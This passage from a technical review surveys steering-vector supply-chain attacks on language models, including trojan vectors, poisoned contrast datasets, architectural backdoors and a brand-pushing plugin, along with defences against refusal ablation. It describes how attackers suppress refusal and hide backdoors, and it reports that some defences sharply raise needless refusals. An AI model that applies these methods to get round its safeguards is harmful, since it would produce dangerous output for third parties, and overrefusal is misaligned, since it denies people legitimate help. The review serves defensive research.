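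A map makes more sense when finding a vector takes a lot of compute or when there are many vectors to transfer, since one fitted map can convert any number of them. For example, an attacker might search for a direction by gradient descent in a small model and convert the result for a large one. A map could also help when the target model does not produce the needed examples, although Zeng and colleagues' method of using a fine-tuned copy is simpler because it needs no map.

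## Steering vectors hidden in shared models and datasets

In the attacks covered so far, the person running the model has usually chosen the steering. But people also download models, precomputed vectors and example texts from strangers, and any of these can introduce steering they did not ask for. A trojan steering vector is a harmful vector placed in something that other people will use. The victim might be a developer who installs a vector to make a chatbot answer in Spanish, or someone who talks to that chatbot. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because the harm comes through a supplier the victim trusts.

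### What people share and what they can check

People already share steering files, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* gives several examples. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, can load a downloaded vector with a single option. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, hosts precomputed vectors for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and public code libraries cover every step from example texts to steered output. People still share steering files much less than whole models.

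| What the recipient gets | Where harmful steering could be | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| A model package | In code that adds a vector while the model runs | The weights, against the original, and the code |
| A precomputed vector | In the vector | Its length, its direction and its effect on test prompts |
| A dataset of contrasting texts | In the wording of the texts | The texts, and the vector they produce |
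| Access to a web service | On the operator's computers | Only the answers |

A recipient can compare a model's weights with the developer's by computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a steered package would pass this test. However, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that ordinary steering requires a change to the inference code. The package must therefore include extra code or a vector file that the recipient's software will load, which a careful recipient can look for. Their own method edits the weights to store a steering effect that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt, so it is not activation steering in the strict sense.

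Attackers can also hide steering in a model's architecture, the sequence of computations that its code defines. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes models that alter one of their MLP layers at runtime whenever a trigger appears in the input. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this made the attacker's chosen outputs far more likely than in the unaltered models.

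Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, audited eight open-source steering libraries. None verifies a signature or checksum on the steering files it loads, and none limits how strong a vector can be. Checking signatures would only partly help, because a signature shows who published a file, not whether it is safe.

Four of the eight libraries can also run code contained in a file while loading it. This is a more basic danger, because an attacker who can run code on someone's computer doesn't need steering. The problem extends beyond steering libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that specially crafted model repositories could run code through the Diffusers library despite a safeguard meant to block unreviewed code. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

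### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu described an early version of the supply-chain attack. In their scenario, an attacker adds a harmful vector to a public model and releases the result through a web service or a sharing site. They tested the attack on two chat models from 2023, Llama-2 and Vicuna v1.5 (fine-tuned from Llama-2). It worked against four aims of safety training: truthfulness, avoiding toxic text, avoiding bias and refusing harmful requests.

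It starts with an unaligned "teacher", typically the base model from which the developer made the chat model. Let a⁺ be the chat model's activation on a prompt at some layer, and a⁻ the teacher's. The vector is the average difference over a set of prompts P:

z = (1/|P|) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

The attacker adds cz to the activation, where c is the steering strength. Since z points from the teacher towards the aligned model, c must be negative to make the chat model behave more like the teacher.

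This subtraction works only if both models have activations of the same size. For the toxicity tests, Wang and Shu took some of their bad examples from a teacher model, Llama-2 13B. Its activations have 5,120 entries and those of the 7B target model have 4,096, so the teacher can only have supplied text for the target to read. These examples appeared in multiple-choice prompts, which show the model an aligned and a misaligned answer labelled A and B. Other prompts were open-ended.

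To choose a layer, Wang and Shu looked for the greatest contrast between the two activations, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(a⁺ ‖ m) + ½ KL(a⁻ ‖ m), where m = (a⁺ + a⁻)/2

KL is the divergence Σ p ln(p/q) from the discussion of coherence. D is 0 for identical probability distributions and at most ln 2, about 0.69, for any two. Activations are not probabilities, so they must first be converted into them, a step the published formula omits. Wang and Shu searched only the middle layers. The method avoids having to generate text to test every layer, but the layer where two models differ most is not necessarily the one where steering changes the answer. The same problem arose with directions that separated two kinds of text well but steered poorly.

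The table shows results for the two 7B models before and after the attack. On every measure except toxic answers, a lower number means a more successful attack. Sentiment is an average score from −1 to 1, and the other measures are percentages.

| Measure | Llama-2, open-ended | Llama-2, multiple choice | Vicuna, open-ended | Vicuna, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 65.48 → 55.32 | 65.12 → 54.10 | 29.38 → 25.21 | 25.21 → 7.83 |
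| Toxic answers (ToxiGen) | 2.71 → 83.00 | 7.71 → 93.00 | 35.29 → 94.43 | 12.86 → 20.57 |
| Sentiment towards groups (BOLD) | 0.669 → 0.232 | 0.693 → 0.684 | 0.331 → 0.168 | 0.074 → 0.140 |
| Refusals of harmful requests (AdvBench) | 75.58 → 48.27 | 75.96 → 23.08 | 81.92 → 1.73 | 95.58 → 54.49 |

Truthfulness fell modestly, by an average of 10.68 points. Wang and Shu compare this drop to the gap between the 70B and 13B versions of Llama-2, but the 7B version outscored both, so the gap is a poor guide to how serious the drop is. The drop was similar across model sizes, at about 10 to 12 points in Llama-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

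Toxicity changed the most, though this measure adds little information beyond the refusal rate. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 minority groups, and a classifier decided whether each response was toxic. On open-ended prompts, the attack cut Llama-2's refusal rate from 97.29% to 17.00% and raised its rate of toxic answers from 2.71% to 83.00%. The two rates add up to exactly 100% both before and after the attack, so the classifier counted every answer that was not a refusal as toxic. Either the steered model was toxic whenever it answered, or the classifier labeled answers toxic because of their subject matter.

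Differences in sentiment between groups measure bias better than average sentiment does, because a model that becomes equally negative about every group is not more biased. In Llama-2, the sentiment score fell from 0.887 to 0.262 for Islam and from 0.751 to −0.038 for Judaism, which more than doubled the gap between them.

The attack's effect on AdvBench depended on the model and the prompt format. With open-ended prompts, the refusal rate fell from 81.92% to 1.73% for Vicuna, but only from 75.58% to 48.27% for Llama-2. Multiple-choice prompts worked better than open-ended ones on Llama-2 but worse on Vicuna. Wang and Shu counted refusals by searching for key phrases, and some of the answers were of little use, such as poor code for sending spam. Zhao and colleagues later measured a 100% refusal rate for unmodified Llama-2 on AdvBench, higher than Wang and Shu's, so differences in prompts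 or scoring evidently affect these numbers.

Wang and Shu compared the open-ended version with three automated prompt attacks. GCG was much the stronger attack on Llama-2, which refused 16% of requests under GCG and 48.27% under steering. On Vicuna the two were nearly equal, with refusal rates of 2.0% for GCG and 1.73% for steering. AutoPrompt left refusal rates of 65% on Llama-2 and 4% on Vicuna, while PEZ barely worked on either. Wang and Shu suspect that steering did badly on Llama-2 because their harmful examples were too far from anything the model would normally write.

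They also present steering as needing less compute than prompt attacks, but their reported times for computing the vectors conflict. The text gives about an hour and a half for the 7B model and nearly 75 hours for the 70B model, while the table gives under five minutes and under two hours, respectively.

Two countermeasures have been proposed without being tested. One is a checker that confirms a deployed model contains no additional files. It would catch a vector added to a package, but users of a web service could not run it, and it would not help someone who installs a vector on purpose. The other is a mechanism inside the model that makes its output meaningless when anyone adds a vector, which would also block harmless steering.

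Wang and Shu's "trojan" vector acts on every prompt rather than waiting for a trigger. Recipients might notice that the model had become less truthful and more hostile, but Wang and Shu did not test this.

### Poisoned steering datasets

A vector that works as labeled is much harder to suspect. In the June 2026 study *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, the attacker publishes a set of contrasting texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended steering strength and a certificate that the vector comes from those texts. A cautious recipient recomputes the vector, reads the texts and tests the vector on harmless prompts before using it.

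Recomputing the vector does not expose the problem, because the problem is in the texts. The attacker changes about 4% to 6% of their tokens, mostly by replacing words with near-synonyms, so that the difference between the two averages also points away from refusal. Anyone who computes the vector from these texts gets the same harmful result, so the certificate proves only that the arithmetic is correct.

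A trial on harmless prompts misses the poisoning for a different reason. Suppose the first number in an activation controls whether the answer is in Spanish, and the second controls how likely the model is to comply with a request. A clean Spanish vector might be (1, 0) and a poisoned one (1, 0.5). The model would comply with a harmless request anyway, so the recipient sees only an answer in Spanish. On a harmful request, the extra 0.5 may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

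The researchers tested four harmless goals (Spanish, French, lowercase text and bold text) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each dataset had 20 pairs of texts, and they repeated each attack three times. They sent the steered models 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models classified the answer as harmful. The judges were instructed to mark incoherent or off-topic answers as safe.

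The poisoned vectors reached attack success rates of 20% to 55%. Clean vectors at the same strength stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations of model and goal, and reached 25% in the other. The lowercase vector on Llama had the largest effect, with success rising from 4% to 55%, though results varied considerably between repetitions (a standard deviation of 13 points). Each result uses whichever of a few plausible strengths most favoured the attacker. This is realistic if recipients use the recommended strength, but the attack might be weaker for those who choose their own.

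The vectors also kept their advertised effects. In six of the eight combinations, the share of harmless answers that showed the promised feature was within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's, and the largest change was an 11-point improvement. The clean lowercase vector for Gemma produced lowercase text only 14% of the time, so a recipient would probably have rejected that one simply because it worked poorly.

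Screening the texts with a language model did not help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, checked them for harmful content and signs of tampering. It flagged all 128 harmful requests included as a control and none of the clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts, 11 of which came from a single original sentence. The flags were spread across at least four of the 24 poisoned datasets, so a recipient who rejected any dataset with a flagged text would have avoided some of the attacks. But an attacker could run the same check first and replace any flagged texts.

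People who install such a vector usually won't get harmful answers themselves, because they have no reason to ask for them. The greater danger is to a company that puts the vector into a public chatbot, where other people will send harmful requests. An attacker who only wants harmful text gains little, since the study covers open-weight models that the attacker could steer directly. The attack matters more if the company's system has something the attacker cannot copy, such as private data or access to tools.

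### Corrupting some of the examples

An attacker could also replace whole examples. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, using datasets for six behaviours, including power-seeking and a desire for self-preservation, on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 800 pairs of answers. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the pairs mostly left steering intact, but corrupting more could change it sharply.

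The arithmetic of averages explains why the kind of corruption matters. Let δ be the clean difference-in-means, and suppose the attacker swaps the positive and negative labels on a share f of the pairs, chosen at random. The vector becomes approximately

(1 − f)δ − fδ = (1 − 2f)δ

If 20% of the labels are swapped, the steering vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, so a higher steering strength would restore most of the effect. Anderson and colleagues found that swapping labels mainly shortened the vector, and that replacing real examples with random text did the same.

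Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour does more damage. If that behaviour has its own vector u, the result is

(1 − f)δ + fu

The vector now also pushes the model towards the second behaviour. If δ and u have the same length and are at right angles, replacing 20% of the pairs gives a vector with a cosine of 0.97 to the intended one. It would look almost correct, but its push along u would be a quarter as strong as its push along δ.

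Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the set. This removed most of the unwanted effect in many cases. It was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, because the injected examples did not stand out. For a similar reason, a robust average would probably do little against the near-synonym attack, which spreads about 120 small edits over 40 texts instead of adding a few extreme examples.

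### Removing the refusal component

The most successful defence against poisoned datasets tested in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* is to compute a refusal direction and subtract the downloaded vector's component along it. Computing the direction requires harmful and harmless requests, which the recipient should get from a source other than the vector's publisher. The paper used 128 of each.

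The defence recovered about 82% of the gap in attack success on average, where the share recovered is

(poisoned − defended) / (poisoned − clean)

For example, if success were 4% with the clean vector and 55% with the poisoned one, recovering 82% of the gap would reduce success to about 13%. The promised feature changed by at most 9 points in any combination, and clean vectors lost almost nothing.

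Removing the refusal component worked much better here than on trait vectors that weaken refusal by accident, where it undid only a small part of the harm in most models. This is probably because the poisoning specifically targets that component. The clean vectors had cosines of at most 0.10 with the direction that suppresses refusal, while the poisoned ones averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. Removing the component therefore takes away most of what the attacker added.

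An attacker who expects this check could limit the overlap. The researchers tested this on the lowercase vector for Llama by rejecting any edit that raised the cosine above a set limit. Attack success was only 5.7% with a limit of 0.10 and 8.3% with a limit of 0.30, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector.

That is good evidence that one way of adapting fails, in one model with one vector. The limited attacker still tried to align the vector with the refusal direction the defender was monitoring. A more capable attacker might aim at one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or optimise for harmful answers without using a direction at all. Vectors that barely overlap with the refusal direction can defeat refusal, as the experiments with random directions and autoencoder features showed. The study also covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

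### A plugin that promotes brands

A trojan vector can also target ordinary users, whereas weakened refusal mostly harms people other than the one asking. Yan and colleagues built a steering plugin that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably but also pushes it to recommend a chosen brand when users ask about products. A small component uses the activation to select which push to apply.

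The plugin was tested on five models and six brands. It raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 16% to 100%, so someone testing the advertised function would see a large improvement. It also raised the share of Llama-3.1 8B's answers to neutral consumer questions that mentioned Mercedes from 8.9% to 95.6%.

That example overstates the attack's effect, because models already mention well-known brands often. Across all models and brands, the rate ranged from 4.4% to 60.0% without the plugin and from 62.2% to 100% with it. Nike's rate in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 60.0% to 84.4%, a much smaller change than a "success rate" of 84.4% suggests. Yan and colleagues give 97.8% as their highest rate, but their results include 100% for Nike on Llama-3.1 8B. They also report a defence that cut attack success by 80%, but they publish no table of results for it.

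Even with those caveats, the plugin is a more plausible commercial threat than a poisoned refusal vector. The attacker has a clear motive, the victim doesn't need to do anything unusual, and a favourable mention of a brand looks like an ordinary answer.

### Cases outside research

There appears to be no public report of a trojan steering vector harming anyone outside research. Documented attacks through shared models have used conventional malware, but they show that people download and run packages from strangers.

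In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository impersonated an OpenAI model that detects personal information, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Its publisher copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the download count.

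*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the closest case to steering. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files. They later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. Like steering, this changed what the model wrote, but through the prompt instead of the activations.

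Models with refusal removed are far more common, but their publishers usually advertise the change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. A user who downloads one has chosen a model without safeguards, so this is not a supply-chain attack.

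Abliterated models could still help hide a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. All of them differ from the original weights, so a checksum cannot show which ones also contain a backdoor.

The lack of known steering cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a harmful vector is a list of numbers that looks much like a harmless one. Appended malware and altered templates leave traces that scans can search for.

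## Detecting and resisting steering

The right defence against steering depends on who controls the model. A company that installs a third party's vector in its chatbot can remove the vector's refusal component, retrain the vector to undo its harm to safety, or run Latent Guard on each request. Someone who steers a private copy to get harmful answers won't use these defences and can delete any checks that come with the code. A defence against this person has to be built into the weights, because the model can't run without them.

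An attacker can compute a new vector from the defended weights, so a defence that stops only vectors from the original model gives little protection. Results against prompt attacks don't show whether a defence stops steering, because a model can resist every known jailbreak prompt and still lose its refusals to ablation.

### Training a model to report steering

A model could in principle notice steering, because the added vector moves its activations away from their usual values. Fonseca Rivera and Africa estimate how noticeable a push is with

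signal = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations at the point of steering. Suppose the push αv has a length of 4. If activations normally vary by about 1 along that direction, the push is four standard deviations out of the ordinary. If they vary by 8, it is only half a standard deviation and looks like an ordinary change of prompt.

To train this ability, they computed vectors for 500 concepts, including emotions, animals and foreign words. Each vector was the activation for a prompt about the concept minus the average activation for 152 everyday words, mostly household objects. In half the steering examples, they added the vector at the prompt's last token, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and trained the model to name the concept. The other half were controls with no vector, a random vector of the same length, or a prompt that named the wrong concept. They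 mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve general abilities. The fine-tuning took about four hours per model on one data-centre graphics card.

They then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought, using 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
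| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported a vector on unsteered prompts in this test, though Gemma did on 4% to 6% of unsteered prompts in a separate test of different token positions. Detection rose abruptly with steering strength, as the formula predicts. In Gemma, it rose from 0% to 94% when the strength quadrupled.

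The trained models recognise a particular family of vectors and miss others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested Gemma on vectors computed in ten other ways and rescaled to the same length. Gemma detected at least 89% of the vectors from methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more with those used in training, and at most 9% from methods with a similarity below 0.3. It did not report any random vectors, which is the behaviour its training rewarded. But Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can also weaken refusal, so a model trained in this way would fail to report some harmful steering. The detection tests used concepts such as "violin" and "justice", so they do not show whether the models would report a vector that suppresses refusal.

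### Detection without resistance

Noticing a vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five trained models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, recomputing the vectors for each one. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often than their original versions, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Gemma's rate rose most, from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because strong steering often made the original models incoherent. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer.

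They also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards compliance with 100 harmful AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of requests each version complied with.

| Steering strength | Original model | Model trained to detect steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| Lowest | 2% | 34% |
| Second | 4% | 37% |
| Third | 13% | 49% |
| Highest | 19% | 55% |

The training itself therefore caused much of the increase in compliance. At the highest steering strength, the trained model complied with 36 percentage points more of the requests than the original did, but it already complied with 22 points more without steering. The steering vector was computed on the original model, so one recomputed on the trained model might have worked better. Fonseca Rivera and Africa scored compliance by matching phrases, which makes the exact rates uncertain, but the scoring method is unlikely to explain a rise from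 1% to 23% in unsteered text.

They attribute the loss of refusal to fine-tuning in general, which other studies have found can erode safety training even when the data is harmless. Fine-tuning a copy on the ordinary instructions alone would show how much of the loss comes from learning to detect steering. Gemma's general abilities also declined, with its MMLU score falling from 73.9% to 51.1% and its GSM8K score from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the weight changes at 70% of full size restored most of both scores but cut detection from 95% to 77%.

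How Gemma detects steering suggests why detection doesn't lead to resistance. Vectors for different concepts start out pointing in different directions, and the later layers gradually turn their effects towards one shared direction (the average cosine with it rises from about 0.2 to 0.75), which makes the model more likely to report an injection. This process doesn't remove the injected vector, which continues to affect the rest of the answer.

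Some models resist steering slightly without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to push models off topic. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself in 3.8% of cases, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering continued. Smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 features associated with this behaviour cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. This resistance might not extend to steering that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the steered answer stays on topic and gives the model less to correct.

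### Latent adversarial training

Instead of training a model to report a push, developers can train it to behave well despite one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this in two alternating steps. For each harmful request, an adversary searches for a change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely:

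choose δ to minimise loss(harmful answer | x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then updates the weights to make the model refuse while δ is in place:

choose weights to minimise loss(refusal | x + δ)

The adversary finds a new perturbation δ for each example as the weights change. Sheshadri and colleagues applied these perturbations at four layers, but only to the prompt tokens, and limited their size to ε. A steering attack can also change the activations at every token of the answer, with no limit on size, so the training covers only some of what an attacker can do.

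The method worked well against prompt attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3 8B, scored by StrongREJECT's judge. The last column shows the rates when refusal training, latent adversarial training and a similar method that perturbs the input embeddings are combined.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training only | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
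| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, but that set was apparently too easy to show the increase in needless refusals. Chen and colleagues found that latent adversarial training raised the same model's rate of needless refusals from 7.4% to 38.4% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound risky.

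The results against steering are much weaker. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of latent adversarial training on Llama-2 7B, in which the adversary tries to disrupt the model's normal answer rather than elicit a harmful one. They computed a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, ablated it at every layer, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They repeated this with directions from differently trained versions of the model.

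| Model under attack | Direction from the model itself | Direction from the original model | Direction from the latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained with perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training raised refusal after ablation from 20.4% to 25.8% when the ablated direction came from the original model. When an attacker recomputed the direction from the trained model, refusal fell to 16.9%, so the apparent gain depended on using an outdated direction. That rate is 3.5 points below the undefended model's, but the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the test does not establish that the training made the model more vulnerable. The direction from the latent-trained model also reduced refusal the most in every version of the model.

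Abbas and colleagues found that the perturbations concentrated the refusal signal, though they had expected them to scatter it. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, up from 54% in the original model. A more concentrated signal is easier for an attacker to estimate and remove.

Sheshadri and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training also did poorly when *INSEP* tested it against attackers who recomputed the direction and chose the most effective layer. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the harm score (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.101 to 0.002 after prefilling, but only from 0.801 to 0.608 after ablation. On Llama-3.2 1B, the average harm score fell to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests. Latent adversarial training therefore worked best against prefilling, and part of its apparent protection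 can come from the model refusing nearly everything.

### Training on simulated jailbroken activations

Chen and colleagues trained their defence on activations that they generated with the search described earlier, which finds directions that turn refusals into harmful answers. The defence is a small network that gives each activation x a score f(x), which training makes high for activations that lead to refusal. While the model runs, the method moves the activation uphill in several small steps:

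x' = x + η∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the slope of the score at x and η is the step size. Where the slope is close to zero, the activation barely moves.

Training alternates between attack and defence. The attack step searches for directions that, when added to the activations of refused requests, move them to points where f is nearly flat, so the defence would have little effect. The defence step then makes f steeper at those points, while a heavy penalty keeps it flat around harmless requests. The training data contain no jailbreak prompts.

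They tested the method with six families of prompt attack, including GCG, PAIR and TAP. In the table, harm is the average StrongREJECT score on HarmBench requests, as a percentage. Needless refusals are the share of borderline OR-Bench questions the model declined.

| Model and defence | Harm | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, none | 14.93 | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, latent adversarial training | 5.05 | 38.4% |
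| Llama-3 8B, simulated activations | 4.01 | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 59.72 | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B, latent adversarial training | 6.70 | 32.3% |
| Mistral 7B, simulated activations | 5.26 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 33.27 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, latent adversarial training | 5.82 | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simulated activations | 4.46 | 23.3% |

The new method blocked prompt attacks slightly better than latent adversarial training and caused fewer needless refusals. It still caused two to twelve times as many needless refusals as the undefended models had. Its training data included 500 questions from OR-Bench, which may have given it an advantage over latent adversarial training on needless refusals.

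Chen and colleagues let an attacker optimise GCG suffixes against the defended Mistral model. Its harm score rose from 7.10 to 12.55, and to 15.54 when the attacker also searched for suffixes that the defence would barely correct. The undefended model scored 63.34, so the defence held up fairly well even against an attacker who knew how it worked.

These attacks all act through the prompt, so the results are not evidence that the defence resists steering, even though steering produced the simulated activations. The defence also runs as a separate component beside the model, so someone with a private copy can leave it out. It could help a company that hosts a model and lets customers add steering vectors, but only if it corrects the activations after the customer's vector is added.

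### Spreading refusal over more directions

Ablation works well when refusal depends mostly on one direction, so several defences try to change that. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the concentration to the opening words of refusals in the training data. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests the same way. The paper measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and k if they spread equally over k perpendicular directions. For the training signal from the first word alone, the stable rank is

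1 / (share of the most common first word)

Dividing 1 by the share of refusals that have the most common opening gives 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the differences between refused requests and the harmless average had a stable rank of only 1 to 3, even though the calculation used 60 requests.

To test the idea, the study trained copies of OLMo-2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy's refusals starting with between 1 and 16 different first words. It compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals when one direction was ablated. The experiment was small and did not test attacks on several directions at once, which are the obvious response to this defence. Varied refusals are unlikely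 to be a complete defence, according to the study.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole refusal instead of its first word. They had GPT-4o write responses to 4,289 harmful requests, each response containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and a short ethical explanation. They trained three models on these and on 5,711 ordinary instructions. To attack the trained models, they recomputed candidate directions and kept the one that most reduced refusal while at least 70% of the answers stayed coherent. They tested the models on 550 harmful questions from CatQA.

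| Model | Original, refusals before and after ablation | Trained, refusals before and after ablation | Trained, MMLU before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% and 20.7% | 100.0% and 92.7% | 46.4 and 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% and 15.1% | 100.0% and 90.9% | 65.0 and 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% and 13.6% | 100.0% and 96.7% | 59.6 and 54.4 |

The effect is large, and it persisted when the vector was recomputed. Training alone lowered the models' MMLU scores by about one point. Ablation then damaged two of the trained models more than it had damaged the originals, which would also make them less useful to an attacker.

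The refusal rates may include responses that weren't refusals, because a judge model sorted responses only into safe and unsafe. A trained model that wrote the neutral overview and then stopped would count as refusing. The study also did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unknown how much the training increases needless refusals. Some increase is likely, because both Qwen models refused more harmful requests after training than before.

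Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result using the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, ablation reduced this distance by 37.8% in the original model and 13.4% in the trained one, which is consistent with a refusal signal that extends beyond the ablated direction. In Llama-2, however, the distance after ablation was smaller in the trained model (61.0) than in the original (83.3), so distance alone cannot explain why the trained model kept refusing.

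### Training against ablation and hiding the direction

Another group of methods ablates the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists results for these methods. One cut attack success on Llama-3 8B from 53% to 10%, and another, which ablates the direction at random, cut attack success by about 95%.

*INSEP* reports less favourable results because it tests several defences on the same models with recomputed directions. The table shows harm scores for Qwen2.5 7B under three attacks. The Heretic tool automatically searches for the most effective ablation settings. ReFAT and ART train the model against ablation, and AMRA is meant to obscure the refusal direction by relabelling the activations that signal refusal.

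| Defence | Ablation | Heretic | Prefilling | Needless refusals | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 5.1% | 99.0% |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 3.9% | 98.7% |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 5.8% | 97.8% |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| *INSEP* | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 6.4% | 100.0% |

ReFAT gave almost no protection against ablation and made prefilling more effective. ART resisted plain ablation but not the automated search. AMRA had the lowest harm scores under both kinds of ablation, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent.

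The defence proposed in *INSEP* makes the refusal direction hard to estimate. It measures how well harmful and harmless requests separate along the difference-in-means direction by

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

Let d be the squared gap between the two averages along that direction, divided by the sum of the variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 3.5, d falls to 0.5, and the difference-in-means contains little of the contrast an attacker needs. Other training terms preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so refusal has to rely on something that remains when this direction is removed.

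*INSEP*'s defence had the best average across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on a score that combines low harm, answer quality and general ability. It scored 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the best competitor and 0.469 for the undefended models. The other defences ran at their published settings, and tuning raised some of their scores by up to 0.32. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best tuned competitor scored 0.763, still below the 0.776 that *INSEP* scored against its most damaging attack.

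*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) misleads the attacker's estimate by adding a strong false signal to the model after training, so that the attacker finds and ablates the decoy while refusal stays in place. The method then removes an "over-refusal" direction from the weights to restore answers to harmless requests, using the same kind of edit that attackers use on refusal. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the decoy cut Heretic's success on Llama-3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Another defence in that review lets the attacker remove refusal but makes most of the resulting answers to hazardous requests false.

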